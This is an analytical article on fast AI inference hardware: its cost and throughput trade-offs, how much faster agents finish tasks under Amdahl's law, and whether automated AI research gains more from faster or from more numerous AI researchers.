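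Erdil's calculations also suggest a low ceiling for k on older GPUs. The highest speed he calculates for Llama 3 70B on H100s is 234 tokens per second, about 6 times a typical 40. By Steinhardt's rule, that is a k of 2.4, and sacrificing more throughput would not raise the speed further. In all these cases, speeding up the model reduces throughput by more than the k² rule implies, modestly at first and by a very large factor near the hardware's limit.

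### What a wafer costs

SRAM hardware avoids that limit, but the machines are expensive. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts of a CS-3 cost about $450,000, including the separate server that stores KV caches. The estimate was $350,000 before memory prices rose in late 2025.

Silicon makes up under 5% of this total, as TSMC charges around $20,000 for a processed 5-nanometre wafer. Each wafer needs custom power converters from Vicor to supply it with 25 kilowatts, and Xie and colleagues believe these converters cost nearly as much as what TSMC supplies. Custom masks, cooling parts and a dozen network interfaces add to the cost, and Cerebras assembles the system itself.

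The price a customer pays differs from the cost of the parts. To compare whole systems roughly, Xie and colleagues treat one wafer as equal in cost to about $1 million of other hardware, enough to buy 16 NVIDIA GPUs or around 50 LP30s. On that basis, the 59 wafers for Kimi K3 would cost about $59 million, the same as about 940 GPUs.

### OpenAI's 750 megawatts

OpenAI signed a contract in December 2025 to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras, which is to deliver it in stages between 2026 and 2028. Each stage runs for three to four years and can be extended to five. OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts.

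OpenAI and Cerebras have close financial ties. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras can repay in computing capacity, and received the right to buy about 33 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing as deliveries proceed. Xie and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could end up owning up to 12% of the company. At the end of 2025, Cerebras reported $24.6 billion of contracted future revenue, essentially all from OpenAI.

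Power draw gives an estimate of how many streams this capacity could run. At about 43 kilowatts per CS-4 wafer, a 59-wafer installation of Kimi K3 draws about 2.6 megawatts, so 750 megawatts would power about 290 installations. If each ran 190 streams of 256,000 tokens, the fleet could run about 55,000 streams at once. The full 2 gigawatts would support about 146,000.

With the same power, an operator could run about 208,000 Rubin GPUs at 3.6 kilowatts each, the middle of the earlier estimate. They would have room for about 14 million such streams if they were split into groups of 64, with a copy of the model in each group. The table repeats the calculation for other context lengths. It assumes that each stream runs at 50 tokens per second on the GPUs and at 1,000 to 2,000 on the wafers, the range Chieng gives for Cerebras's largest models.

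| Average context (tokens) | Streams on wafers | Streams on GPUs | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 220,000 | 42 million | 5 to 10 |
| 185,000 | 75,000 | 18 million | 6 to 12 |
| 256,000 | 55,000 | 14 million | 6 to 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,000 | 3.9 million | 7 to 14 |

These figures depend on the favourable assumptions that every wafer is the newer type, all the power reaches the processors, and both fleets keep their memory full of 8-bit caches for streams that never pause. OpenAI's models may be larger or smaller than Kimi K3. The first deliveries were probably CS-3s, which draw about 25 kilowatts per wafer. A fleet of only CS-3s could have about 500 installations, and each stream would run at roughly half the speed.

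Cooling and other overheads would reduce these totals. If they took a fifth of the 750 megawatts, the rest would support 230 installations and 44,000 long streams. Cooling may well take a larger share of the power for wafers than for GPUs. A CS-3 needs coolant at about 21°C, and Cerebras's Oklahoma site has a large chiller plant to provide it. NVIDIA's racks accept water at up to 45°C, which outside air can cool for much of the year.

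The GPU figures in the table are probably the more optimistic ones. Reading a full Rubin memory takes 15 milliseconds, so at 50 tokens per second only 5 milliseconds per token remain for delays and exchanges between chips. Attention over long contexts also takes a lot of arithmetic. If the GPUs reached half of the calculated output, c would be between about 2.5 and 7.

Measured by money rather than power, c is about a third higher, because one wafer costs as much as 16 GPUs but uses as much power as 12. This assumes that the newer wafers and GPUs have the same relative prices as the older ones.

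There is less evidence from Groq's chips. ServeTheHome gives a total of 11,000 tokens per second for an LPX rack running Gemma 4 31B. At an estimated 600 watts per chip, the rack draws as much power as 43 Rubin GPUs. Those GPUs would match its output if each served about five streams at 50 tokens per second. If each could serve 50 such streams, c would be about 10. However, NVIDIA had set up the rack for speed, and another setting might give more total output.

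Together these estimates put c between 3 and 20 for a model of Kimi K3's size. If OpenAI's Ultrafast tier runs on Cerebras hardware, its sixfold price suggests that c is in the lower part of that range. Judging by the contract, that price seems to leave plenty of room for profit and idle time. Spread over 290 installations, $24.6 billion comes to about $85 million each, or $21 million to $28 million a year. An installation that ran 190 streams at 1,000 tokens per second all year would produce 6 trillion tokens, at $3.60 to $4.70 per million. OpenAI charges $60 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast, although that price also has to cover prefill time.

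Steinhardt's rule would give a c of 4.5 to 6.3 for the 20- to 40-fold speedups in the table. Those values are inside the range because a buyer who wants that much speed can switch to chips with shorter delays. On GPUs alone, the rule underestimates c.

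## How much sooner agents finish their tasks

Generating tokens eight times faster rarely makes an agent finish its task eight times faster. Agents also spend time reading, running tools and waiting for people, and a faster chip leaves most of that time unchanged. The end-to-end speedup is how many times faster the agent finishes the whole task, including the waiting.

### The steps a fast chip shortens

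Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. Software on the user's machine sends the request over the network, and the provider's hardware does prefill on any new text. The model reasons for a while and then writes a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The user's machine runs the command and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats. Later the agent edits the file and runs the tests, which may take minutes. It may also stop to ask a person for permission.

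Fast decode hardware reduces the time an agent spends reasoning and writing. It reduces prefill time only if it also handles prefill, and does so faster. Network calls, test runs and waiting for people take as long as before.

Reasoning can account for most of what an agent writes. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for generating tokens, examines eight customer-service episodes in which reasoning made up 86% of the agent's tokens. A tool cannot start until the model has finished writing the call, whereas a chatbot user can start reading while the model is still writing. A small model on a GPU takes about 2 milliseconds per token, so a turn of 1,000 tokens takes two to three seconds. Fifteen such turns take half a minute, not counting time for tools.

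### Amdahl's law and the GDPval test

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster:

end-to-end speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent generating tokens, and s is the token speedup. If an agent spends 80% of its time generating tokens and the new chip generates them 10 times as fast, the task takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.28 of the original time, a speedup of about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast chip could not speed up the task by more than a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is 5 in this case.

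Cerebras published a test that allows a rough estimate of f. On July 31, 2026, it ran GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software on tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs, financial models and engineering reports. Er reports that the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times sooner than the standard one, with no loss of quality. According to Cerebras (2026), both versions used the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings.

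OpenAI puts the token speedup at up to 14. With s = 14 and an end-to-end speedup of 5.6, the formula gives an f of about 0.88 and a maximum end-to-end speedup of about 8.7. Doubling the token speed to 28 times the standard rate would raise the end-to-end speedup only to 6.8.

The estimate is rough, mainly because 14 is the maximum speedup for token generation. If the tokens arrived only 10 times as fast on average, f would be 0.91 and the ceiling 11.5. At 7 times as fast, the ceiling would be 24. The formula also assumes that the whole gain came from faster token generation, although a preview service with few customers may have had shorter queues or faster prefill. Cerebras ran the test itself on what it calls a "quality-matched" sample, which presumably means it compared only tasks on which both versions did about equally well.

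### Humanity's Last Exam

Cerebras also tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 roughly doctorate-level questions. It finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, took 78 hours and 27 minutes, or 7 times as long, with comparable accuracy.

This comparison is weak evidence about hardware alone, because the models differ too. Each ran in its own company's agent software, and both used the "xhigh" reasoning setting, which may not mean the same amount of reasoning in each. At the same output speed, a model that needs half as many tokens per question writes them in half the time. Er reports that Ultrafast's output speed is 11 times that of Fable 5, but without token counts for the two runs, nobody can separate the effect of speed from that of the number of tokens.

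Two weeks later, Cerebras wrote that Ultrafast completed successful work on matched exam questions 6.9 times faster, but did not name the system it was compared with. Because the figure is so close to 7, it may come from the same comparison with Fable 5. If the comparison was instead with standard GPT-5.6 Sol, f would be about 0.92.

### Timings from outside the companies

By early December 2026, no independent tester appears to have published timings of whole agent tasks with the same model on fast and ordinary hardware. The closest test is by Artificial Analysis, which timed a single response from Kimi K2.6. VentureBeat reports that Cerebras was more than six times faster than the nearest competitor, Clarifai, and about 57 times faster than the slowest provider. Cerebras had a 6.7-fold lead in token speed, so nearly all of that lead seems to carry over to a single response. But the test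 involved no tools, and agents lose much of the benefit when they use tools.

Willison (2026), a software developer with early access to GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, had the impression that it was significantly faster than OpenAI's other models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) compares estimates of how long Spark and the full GPT-5.3-Codex take on coding benchmarks. Each estimate is the sum of the time for output, prefill, tools and the network. Part of any time saved may come from Spark doing less work, since it is a smaller model and by default makes minimal edits and runs tests only when the user asks.

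Spark showed that small delays matter once tokens arrive quickly. Yu and Nathan, two OpenAI engineers, explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (2026) that earlier flagship models generated about 65 tokens per second, so slowly that users didn't notice the time OpenAI's servers spent checking and preparing each request. At nearly 1,000 tokens per second, users noticed the wait. Suppose a request produces 214 tokens and the servers take one second to check and prepare it. That second is 23% of the total time at 65 tokens per second and 82% at 1,000.

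OpenAI's servers used to reprocess the whole conversation at every turn. Its engineers switched to a persistent connection, so the user's machine sends only what is new and the server keeps the rest in memory. This and other changes made agent loops up to 40% faster.

InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents* describes an independent test of the persistent connection on three coding tasks, with simulated tool results. With GPT-5.4, the average task took 28.9 seconds with the connection and 40.8 without it. The connection probably explains only part of this difference. The wait for the first token fell by 0.14 seconds per turn, which over ten turns accounts for 1.4 of the 11.9 seconds saved. The model also sent back 29% less data, the same percentage by which the total time fell, so it may have written less in those runs. The tester ran each configuration only three times.

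### How agents divide their time

Researchers have measured how agents' time divides between models and tools more often than they have measured the speedup itself, and their results vary widely. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak et al., 2026) ran Claude Code with two open models of about 30 billion parameters on a pair of H100 GPUs. Across five benchmarks, the model accounted for 71 to 98% of the running time. Decode took at least 91% of the model's time, because the system kept the KV cache between turns.

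*SPORK* (2026), a paper on overlapping tool calls with generation, reports that tool calls took 16 to 37% of the total time on three benchmarks. Their share was largest on BrowseComp, which requires web searches. The median tool call there took 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more.

Tools take more of the time in other measurements. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that running tools took 54 to 73% of the time for every model tested. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents, the model took 40 to 45% of the time, and starting the agent and its isolated working environment took 31 to 48%.

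*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is the largest record of everyday use. It covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers, including the researchers, used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. The agents spent 2,783 hours responding to requests, 41% of that time on generation and about 60% on tools.

The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares, assuming that all the time in the model gets 14 times shorter.

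| Measurement | Share of time in the model | End-to-end speedup | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, data analysis (DABStep) | 96–98% | 9–11 | 25–50 |
| Yuan and colleagues, assistant tasks (GAIA), lowest share | 71% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| *SPORK*, database tasks (tau2-bench) | 84% | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| *SPORK*, web research (BrowseComp) | 63% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues, everyday coding | 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
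| *AgentCgroup*, coding tasks | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 | 1.7–1.8 |
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 27–46% | 1.3–1.7 | 1.4–1.9 |

GDPval's 88% is near the top of this range, which makes sense because the benchmark consists largely of writing documents. Agents that build and test software should gain much less overall.

A typical coding request could still gain a lot. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, the median request had 29 seconds of generation, while the median tool time was 0.3 seconds. Calls longer than a minute made up only 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. A fast chip would make most requests feel much quicker but would reduce the total hours by less than 40%.

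Some of the time in the "model" column would not shrink. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues estimate a 3.1-second wait before the first token of each step, which includes prefill, queues and the network. The median Codex step then produces 184 tokens, which takes 3 seconds at the median speed of 61 tokens per second. Generating those tokens 14 times as fast would cut the step from 6.1 seconds to 3.3, making it only 1.8 times as fast.

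However, some "tool" time is spent running a model. An agent can call a sub-agent, a second copy of the model with its own task, and the studies count the sub-agent's whole running time as one tool call. In the GAIA runs of Yuan and colleagues, these calls averaged 5 to 15 minutes in three of the four model settings. A fast chip would shorten them too, so the ceiling for GAIA in the table is probably too low.

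A case from kernel development shows how little inference speed can help when tests are slow. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, tracked down a graphics driver bug with an AI's help. The fix changed one line, but finding it took 24 patches that added debugging output and 18 kernel restarts. A faster inference chip would not have shortened any of those restarts. The AI also repeatedly concluded that the problem was impossible to solve, and Torvalds had to keep the investigation going.

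People are often the slowest part of a task. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, 92% of the elapsed time was spent waiting for the user, partly because developers left sessions open for days. With each gap capped at one hour, the share was still 64%. An agent that works without supervision avoids most of this waiting.

### Tokens per second and human thinking speed

People who forecast the effects of AI often want to know how fast a model thinks compared with a person. The simplest way to estimate this is to compare word rates. People speak at about 150 words per minute, or roughly 3.3 tokens per second. By that measure, a model writing 50 tokens per second is 15 times as fast as a person talking, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second is 225 times as fast. Steinhardt's guess of 5 times human speed was also this kind of comparison.

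But a token and a spoken word may not represent the same amount of thought. Much human thinking doesn't happen in words, and an experienced programmer may see at a glance what a model works out over pages of text. A person talking continuously for eight hours would produce about 96,000 tokens, and a model running at 750 tokens per second produces tokens 225 times as fast. If the model needed 10 million tokens to do eight hours of human work, however, it would take 3.7 hours at that speed, making it only about twice as fast as the person. At 50 tokens per second, it would take more than two days.

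Reports of millions of tokens per task are common, but most of those tokens are input. The count includes the whole conversation again at each step, even though the hardware mostly reuses the KV cache. In Zhu and colleagues' data, an average request involved about 1.4 million input tokens and fewer than 5,000 output tokens, with output making up 0.34% of the total.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects, allows agents and developers to be compared on the same tasks. In December 2024, one of the leading systems used around 8 million tokens per problem. Experienced developers estimated for OpenAI how long each fix would take a person, and the median estimate was between 15 minutes and an hour. If the system had written all 8 million tokens one after another, it would have taken 44 hours at 50 tokens per second and 3 hours at the fast chip's 750, far longer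 than the developer in both cases.

If only 0.34% of the tokens were output, though, the system wrote about 27,000 tokens per problem. That takes 9 minutes at the standard speed of 50 tokens per second and 36 seconds at the fast chip's 750. Counting only generation time, the agent is roughly 2 to 7 times as fast as the developer at the standard speed and 25 to 100 times as fast on the fast chip.

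Tool use reduces this advantage again. At the ratio Zhu and colleagues measured, 9 minutes of generation would come with about 13 minutes of tool use.

| | 50 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 27,000 tokens | 9 min | 0.6 min |
| Running tools | 13 min | 13 min |
| Total | 22 min | 14 min |
| Speed relative to a developer (15 to 60 min) | 0.7 to 2.7 times | 1.1 to 4.4 times |

The example combines figures from different systems, and tests on these bugs may run faster than the developers' own tools, which would favour the agent. Even so, it shows that comparing the agent and the developer by words produced can give a very different multiple from comparing them by work finished. Generating tokens 15 times as fast raises the agent's speed relative to the developer by a factor of only 1.6.

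### Parallel attempts and sub-agents

A provider can also try to finish a task sooner by running several copies of a model at once at ordinary speed. InfoQ reports that a typical engineer on OpenAI's Codex team already runs four to eight agents in parallel. How well parallel agents replace a single faster one depends on whether the task can be divided and whether anyone can recognise a good answer.

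In the simplest arrangement, every copy attempts the whole task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. This arrangement works well for fixing a bug when there is a reliable test, because the software can check every attempt and keep one that passes. Without such a test, something has to choose among the answers and may choose badly. The attempts are also not fully independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

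In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model was tested on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 170 times as many tokens and made about half as many errors.

Running more attempts in parallel improves the chance of success but doesn't shorten the chain of reasoning an answer requires. If a problem takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, a thousand copies running at 50 tokens per second will each take 33 minutes, while a single copy at 750 tokens per second will take a little over 2 minutes.

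Sub-agents can shorten the chain itself if parts of the work are independent, as when an agent has to read 20 files or check several possible causes of a failure. Amdahl's law applies here too, with f as the share of the work that can be divided and s as the number of sub-agents. If half of those 100,000 tokens can be divided among 10 sub-agents, the longest chain falls to 55,000 tokens, a speedup of 1.8. The speedup can't exceed 2, however many sub-agents there are. A fast chip speeds up both halves, and an operator can use one together with sub-agents. OpenAI says its engineers use Ultrafast to investigate several possible causes of an outage at once, and it plans for Codex to hand out tasks to many models in parallel.

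Current agents do little work in parallel within a task. Zhu and colleagues found an average of 1.2 tool calls per step, so agents usually run one tool and wait for the result. Running more tools at once would shorten the total time spent waiting for them, which a fast chip cannot reduce.

Longer reasoning can sometimes do the same by making some tool calls unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues ran the open model Gemma with and without a reasoning phase before each action. On a set of data tasks, the version that reasoned first took an average of 18 turns, while the other averaged 109, with one run reaching 786. The gap was so large because the version without reasoning kept retrying file edits, 95% of which failed. The difference was much smaller with Qwen, the other model in the study. Where extra reasoning prevents failed calls, a fast chip keeps the added reasoning time short, and the agent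 may gain more than Amdahl's law predicts from how it divided its time before.

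## Whether research gains more from faster AI researchers or from more of them

A company that automates its AI research can spend its budget on many automated researchers (AI agents able to do the work of a human AI researcher) running at ordinary speed, or on far fewer running on fast chips. If a fast chip runs each copy 14 times as fast but produces only a fifth as many tokens per dollar, one fast copy costs as much as 70 slow ones. The fast chips are worthwhile only if research is hard to divide among researchers working at the same time.

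### Why ten researchers are slower than one at ten times the speed

If a researcher works ten times as fast and nothing else holds up the work, they can take the same steps in the same order and finish ten years of research in one. Ten researchers at ordinary speed rarely manage this, because some steps can't begin until someone has finished an earlier one, two people may each spend a month on the same idea, and everyone loses time explaining their work to the others.

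Trammell, who heads economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, contrasts research with ordinary production in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory owner who doubles all the inputs can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But two research teams that do the same work produce only one result, because a second copy of an algorithm is worth nothing. Trammell also gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

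Economists usually describe this loss with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of an algorithm, I is the amount of research being done at one time, and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. λ, the parallelisation exponent, measures how much a larger research effort speeds up progress at any given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by 41%, and if λ is 0, it has no effect.

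The equation has no separate term for speed, but one is easy to add. If every researcher works s times as fast, and so does everything they depend on, then s months of progress happen in one month. The rate of progress is therefore proportional to s, but it grows with the number of researchers, n, only as n^λ. If λ is below 1, a tenfold gain in speed raises the rate of progress more than a tenfold increase in the number of researchers.

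### The evidence on λ

The best measurement comes from computer chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have improved steadily since 2013. They converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced it, so a rise of about 99 rating points counts as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. Their best fit gives a λ of 0.39 (standard error 0.08). At that value, ten times the effort makes progress about 2.5 times as fast.

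Stockfish is an unusually good case for separating λ from β because its testing effort rose and fell over the years while its efficiency did not follow the same pattern. But the input is a count of tests, so the result may apply more to running extra experiments than to hiring extra people. Effort may also have risen when progress looked easy, which would bias the estimate, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for that.

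The same method fails on the whole US economy. Research effort and productivity both grew fairly steadily from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data carry about as much information on λ as three independent observations. The best fit is 1.33, but the standard error is more than 0.8, so λ could still be 0 or 1. An influential study of the same data by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of four areas of software, including computer vision. Their median estimates run from 1.3 to 2.1, but the 90% range for computer vision is 0.29 to 6.0, and these results depend heavily on their starting assumptions.

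*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines earlier economic estimates of how quickly returns to research inputs diminish. The estimates vary so much that the size of the effect is hard to determine, though Erdil and colleagues interpret the combined result as showing fairly strong diminishing returns.

Forecasters of AI progress have mostly chosen a value by judgement. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) but says it knows of no good evidence for the figure.

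λ probably also depends on the size of the group. At 0.4, going from 100 researchers to 1,000 would speed up progress 2.5 times, which is believable. But if 0.4 applied all the way down to a single person, a laboratory of 1,000 would achieve only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast, which seems too little. The first few colleagues can usually find separate work, and the ten-thousandth has more trouble. A plausible range for large groups is therefore about 0.3 to 0.7, with little to favour any one value inside it.

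### Epoch AI's argument about a ceiling

Even with a low λ, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. If λ is 0.4, making progress 100 times as fast takes 100,000 times as many researchers, and AI researchers can be copied that many times if there are enough chips to run them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) predicts that soon after companies fully automate AI research, they will run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

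Forecasts of explosive growth rest on this property. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why, using Jones's equation. Once AI does all the research, the research effort is proportional to A itself, because better algorithms let the same chips do more research. Substituting A for I gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and A reaches infinity in finite time. If β is larger, progress slows down. In the Stockfish data, λ ÷ β is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so it is only about one standard error below the threshold of 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between several research sectors and the wider economy. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation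 elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in the model.

Trammell objects that no such model should let λ stay constant as the number of researchers grows without limit. At any moment, a field's tools and methods, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, can absorb only so much work. Examples are a simulator accurate enough to let engineers test many changes to a production line at once, and the software with which Anthropic coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort the field can absorb. Trammell thinks the effort available has usually been the smaller of the two, which would explain why nobody has needed a term for the field's limit, but automation could raise the effort available above that limit.

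What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

| Growth of parallelization technology | Result of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Explosive growth, as in the usual models |
| Faster than the technology as a whole, but slower than research effort | Explosive growth, but later |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Possibly a higher growth rate, but no endless acceleration |

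Historical growth rates can't be used to tell which case applies, because they come from a period when the ceiling did not matter. But if algorithms have improved more slowly than the research effort behind them has grown, Trammell's model also gives no explosion, provided the inputs stay fixed.

The argument bears directly on the choice between speed and numbers. Below the ceiling, extra copies help somewhat. At the ceiling, they add nothing until someone improves the tools, and faster work is one of the few things that still helps, since it shortens the sequence of steps that no headcount can remove. Trammell makes this point about experiments, which consist partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster-running chips shorten each one. (An inference chip shortens the thinking between experiments, and not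 the training runs themselves.)

Nobody has measured where the ceiling is. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that limit rises with better coordination software. Until someone runs such a test, the argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume billions of copies, but it gives no figure for thousands or millions.

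### The slow-corporations thought experiment

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, starts with a company whose researchers have very little time, because people find it hard to guess how much a company would gain from very fast ones. The three imaginary companies below have the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by one H100 GPU.

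| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median at a frontier company | Today's mix | World's 100 best |
| H100 GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100-years in total | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work at 50 times human speed. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If so, they argue, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also be worth at least a factor of 10, and their best guess is 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but automation would barely help has to explain why more speed would stop mattering just at today's speed.

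The post allows for worse returns in larger groups by pairing a fivefold cut in staff, from 4,000 people to 800, with a 50-fold increase, from 4,000 to 200,000. This is roughly the same as using a λ of 0.7 for the cut and 0.3 for the increase, since both changes then alter progress by a factor of about three.

With those exponents, most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. Its extra staff multiply its effective labour by 3.2 relative to NormalCorp, and its extra speed multiplies it by 50, for a total factor of about 160. Under the post's assumptions, the same chips could instead run 10 million copies at human speed, but at a λ of 0.3 these would provide only about 10 times NormalCorp's labour. The post leaves out the efficiency gained by running models slowly. Even if that gain were fivefold, the resulting 50 million slow copies would provide only about 17 times NormalCorp's labour.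 The guess of 20 for AutomatedCorp is far below 160 because the amount of computing for experiments stays the same.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One argued that SlowCorp would fail for an irrelevant reason, because it would have 625,000 GPUs per researcher but no time for an ordinary large training run, and nobody has developed methods for working that way. The reader said a fair comparison needs a SlowCorp whose whole field developed under such constraints, and found it impossible to guess how that company would do. This objection weakens the post's argument considerably, because part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from a sudden change of circumstances, and AutomatedCorp gets no corresponding advantage.

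Another reader doubted that large numbers of AI researchers would find much to do. A thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over, and the work of managing them might grow faster than their number. The reader thought a tenfold acceleration was more likely than a twentyfold one. Someone replied in the comments that AutomatedCorp doesn't depend on having so many researchers. Even with a λ of 0.4, about the harshest penalty the commenter had heard of, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to a fivefold gain in speed, and the AI researchers are also 50 times as fast. The objection applies mainly to adding more copies, so if it is right, it strengthens the case for faster ones.

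One commenter treated the extra speed as more time to think between experiments, and suspected that the benefit of thinking longer about the next experiment falls off steeply. Another suggested drawing research as a tree of steps. Extra workers hardly help if the tree is deep and narrow, because each discovery depends on the one before, but in a wide tree they can work around any slow step. Someone replied that drawing such trees would add little beyond looking at how parallel AI research already is. None of the participants had data on either point.

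### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Forethought puts explicit numbers on both quantities. Its authors define full automation as the point when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They then apply a simple formula:

progress = (speed × copies^λ)^α

The exponent α, set at 0.5, is the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than from computing power for experiments. With λ at 0.6, thirty times as many copies make progress 30^0.3 or 2.8 times as fast, and a thirtyfold speedup makes it 30^0.5 or 5.5 times as fast. Together they make it 15 times as fast. Forethought compared this with surveys of researchers and other estimates, most of them between 5 and 28, and settled on a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32.

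Thirty copies at 30 times human speed do 900 times the work of one person, and so do 900 copies at human speed. The table applies the formula to the same amount of labour, divided differently between the number of copies and their speed.

| Copies per researcher | Speed of each | Progress at λ = 0.4 | at λ = 0.6 | at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900× | 30× | 30× | 30× |
| 30 | 30× | 11× | 15× | 21× |
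| 900 | 1× | 3.9× | 7.7× | 15× |

If the copies were slowed to human speed and there were 30 times as many of them, the acceleration would be halved with Forethought's λ and cut by almost two-thirds with a λ of 0.4. A forecast that counts only the AI workforce's total labour would give the same result for all three rows.

The division between speed and number of copies also changes as AI improves. Forethought cites an estimate by Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective computing power might make AIs much more capable and allow 1,000 times as many copies, but make each only four times as fast. If better software mainly adds copies, speed becomes the scarcer of the two, and hardware that supplies it becomes more valuable.

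On real machines, though, a company gives up more than 30 slow copies for each one that is 30 times as fast, because fast hardware produces fewer tokens in total for the same money. If GPUs produce five times as many tokens per dollar, the same budget runs 4,500 copies at human speed, and Forethought's formula gives them a factor of 12.5, not far below the fast copies' 15. If GPUs produce ten times as many, the slow copies match the fast ones.

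### A break-even model

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows how the choice depends on the hardware and on λ. It assumes that

progress ∝ speed × (number of copies)^λ

Suppose fast hardware makes each copy k times as fast and cuts total output by a factor of c for the same budget, so that the number of copies falls by a factor of c × k. (This k is a speedup, unlike the k in Steinhardt's rule.) Progress then changes by

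k × (1 ÷ (c × k))^λ = k^(1 − λ) ÷ c^λ

If k is 14, OpenAI's advertised maximum on Cerebras hardware, and c is 5, near the low end of the estimated range of 3 to 20, the company replaces every 70 slow copies with one fast copy. At a λ of 0.5, progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast as before. At a λ of 0.8, it becomes about half as fast as before, because 70 researchers who divide their work that well achieve more together than a single researcher who is 14 times as fast.

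End-to-end speedups are smaller: 5.6 in Cerebras's test on professional tasks, and only about 1.6 for everyday coding.

| k, with c = 5 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (tokens only) | 2.6× | 1.7× | 1.1× | 0.5× |
| 5.6 (professional tasks) | 1.5× | 1.06× | 0.8× | 0.4× |
| 1.6 (everyday coding) | 0.7× | 0.6× | 0.5× | 0.3× |

If the fast copies work 5.6 times as fast, they are barely ahead at a λ of 0.5 and well behind at 0.8. Even this assumes that the fast machine serves other copies whenever one is waiting for a tool, so no tokens are wasted. If each copy instead held its place on the machine while waiting, the company would still have one-seventieth as many copies, each only 5.6 times as fast, and progress at a λ of 0.5 would fall to about two-thirds of what the slower copies achieve.

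Setting the change to 1 gives the value of λ at which the two fleets are equally good:

break-even λ = ln k ÷ (ln k + ln c)

Below this value the company should buy speed, and above it, copies.

| k | c = 3 | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 5.6 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
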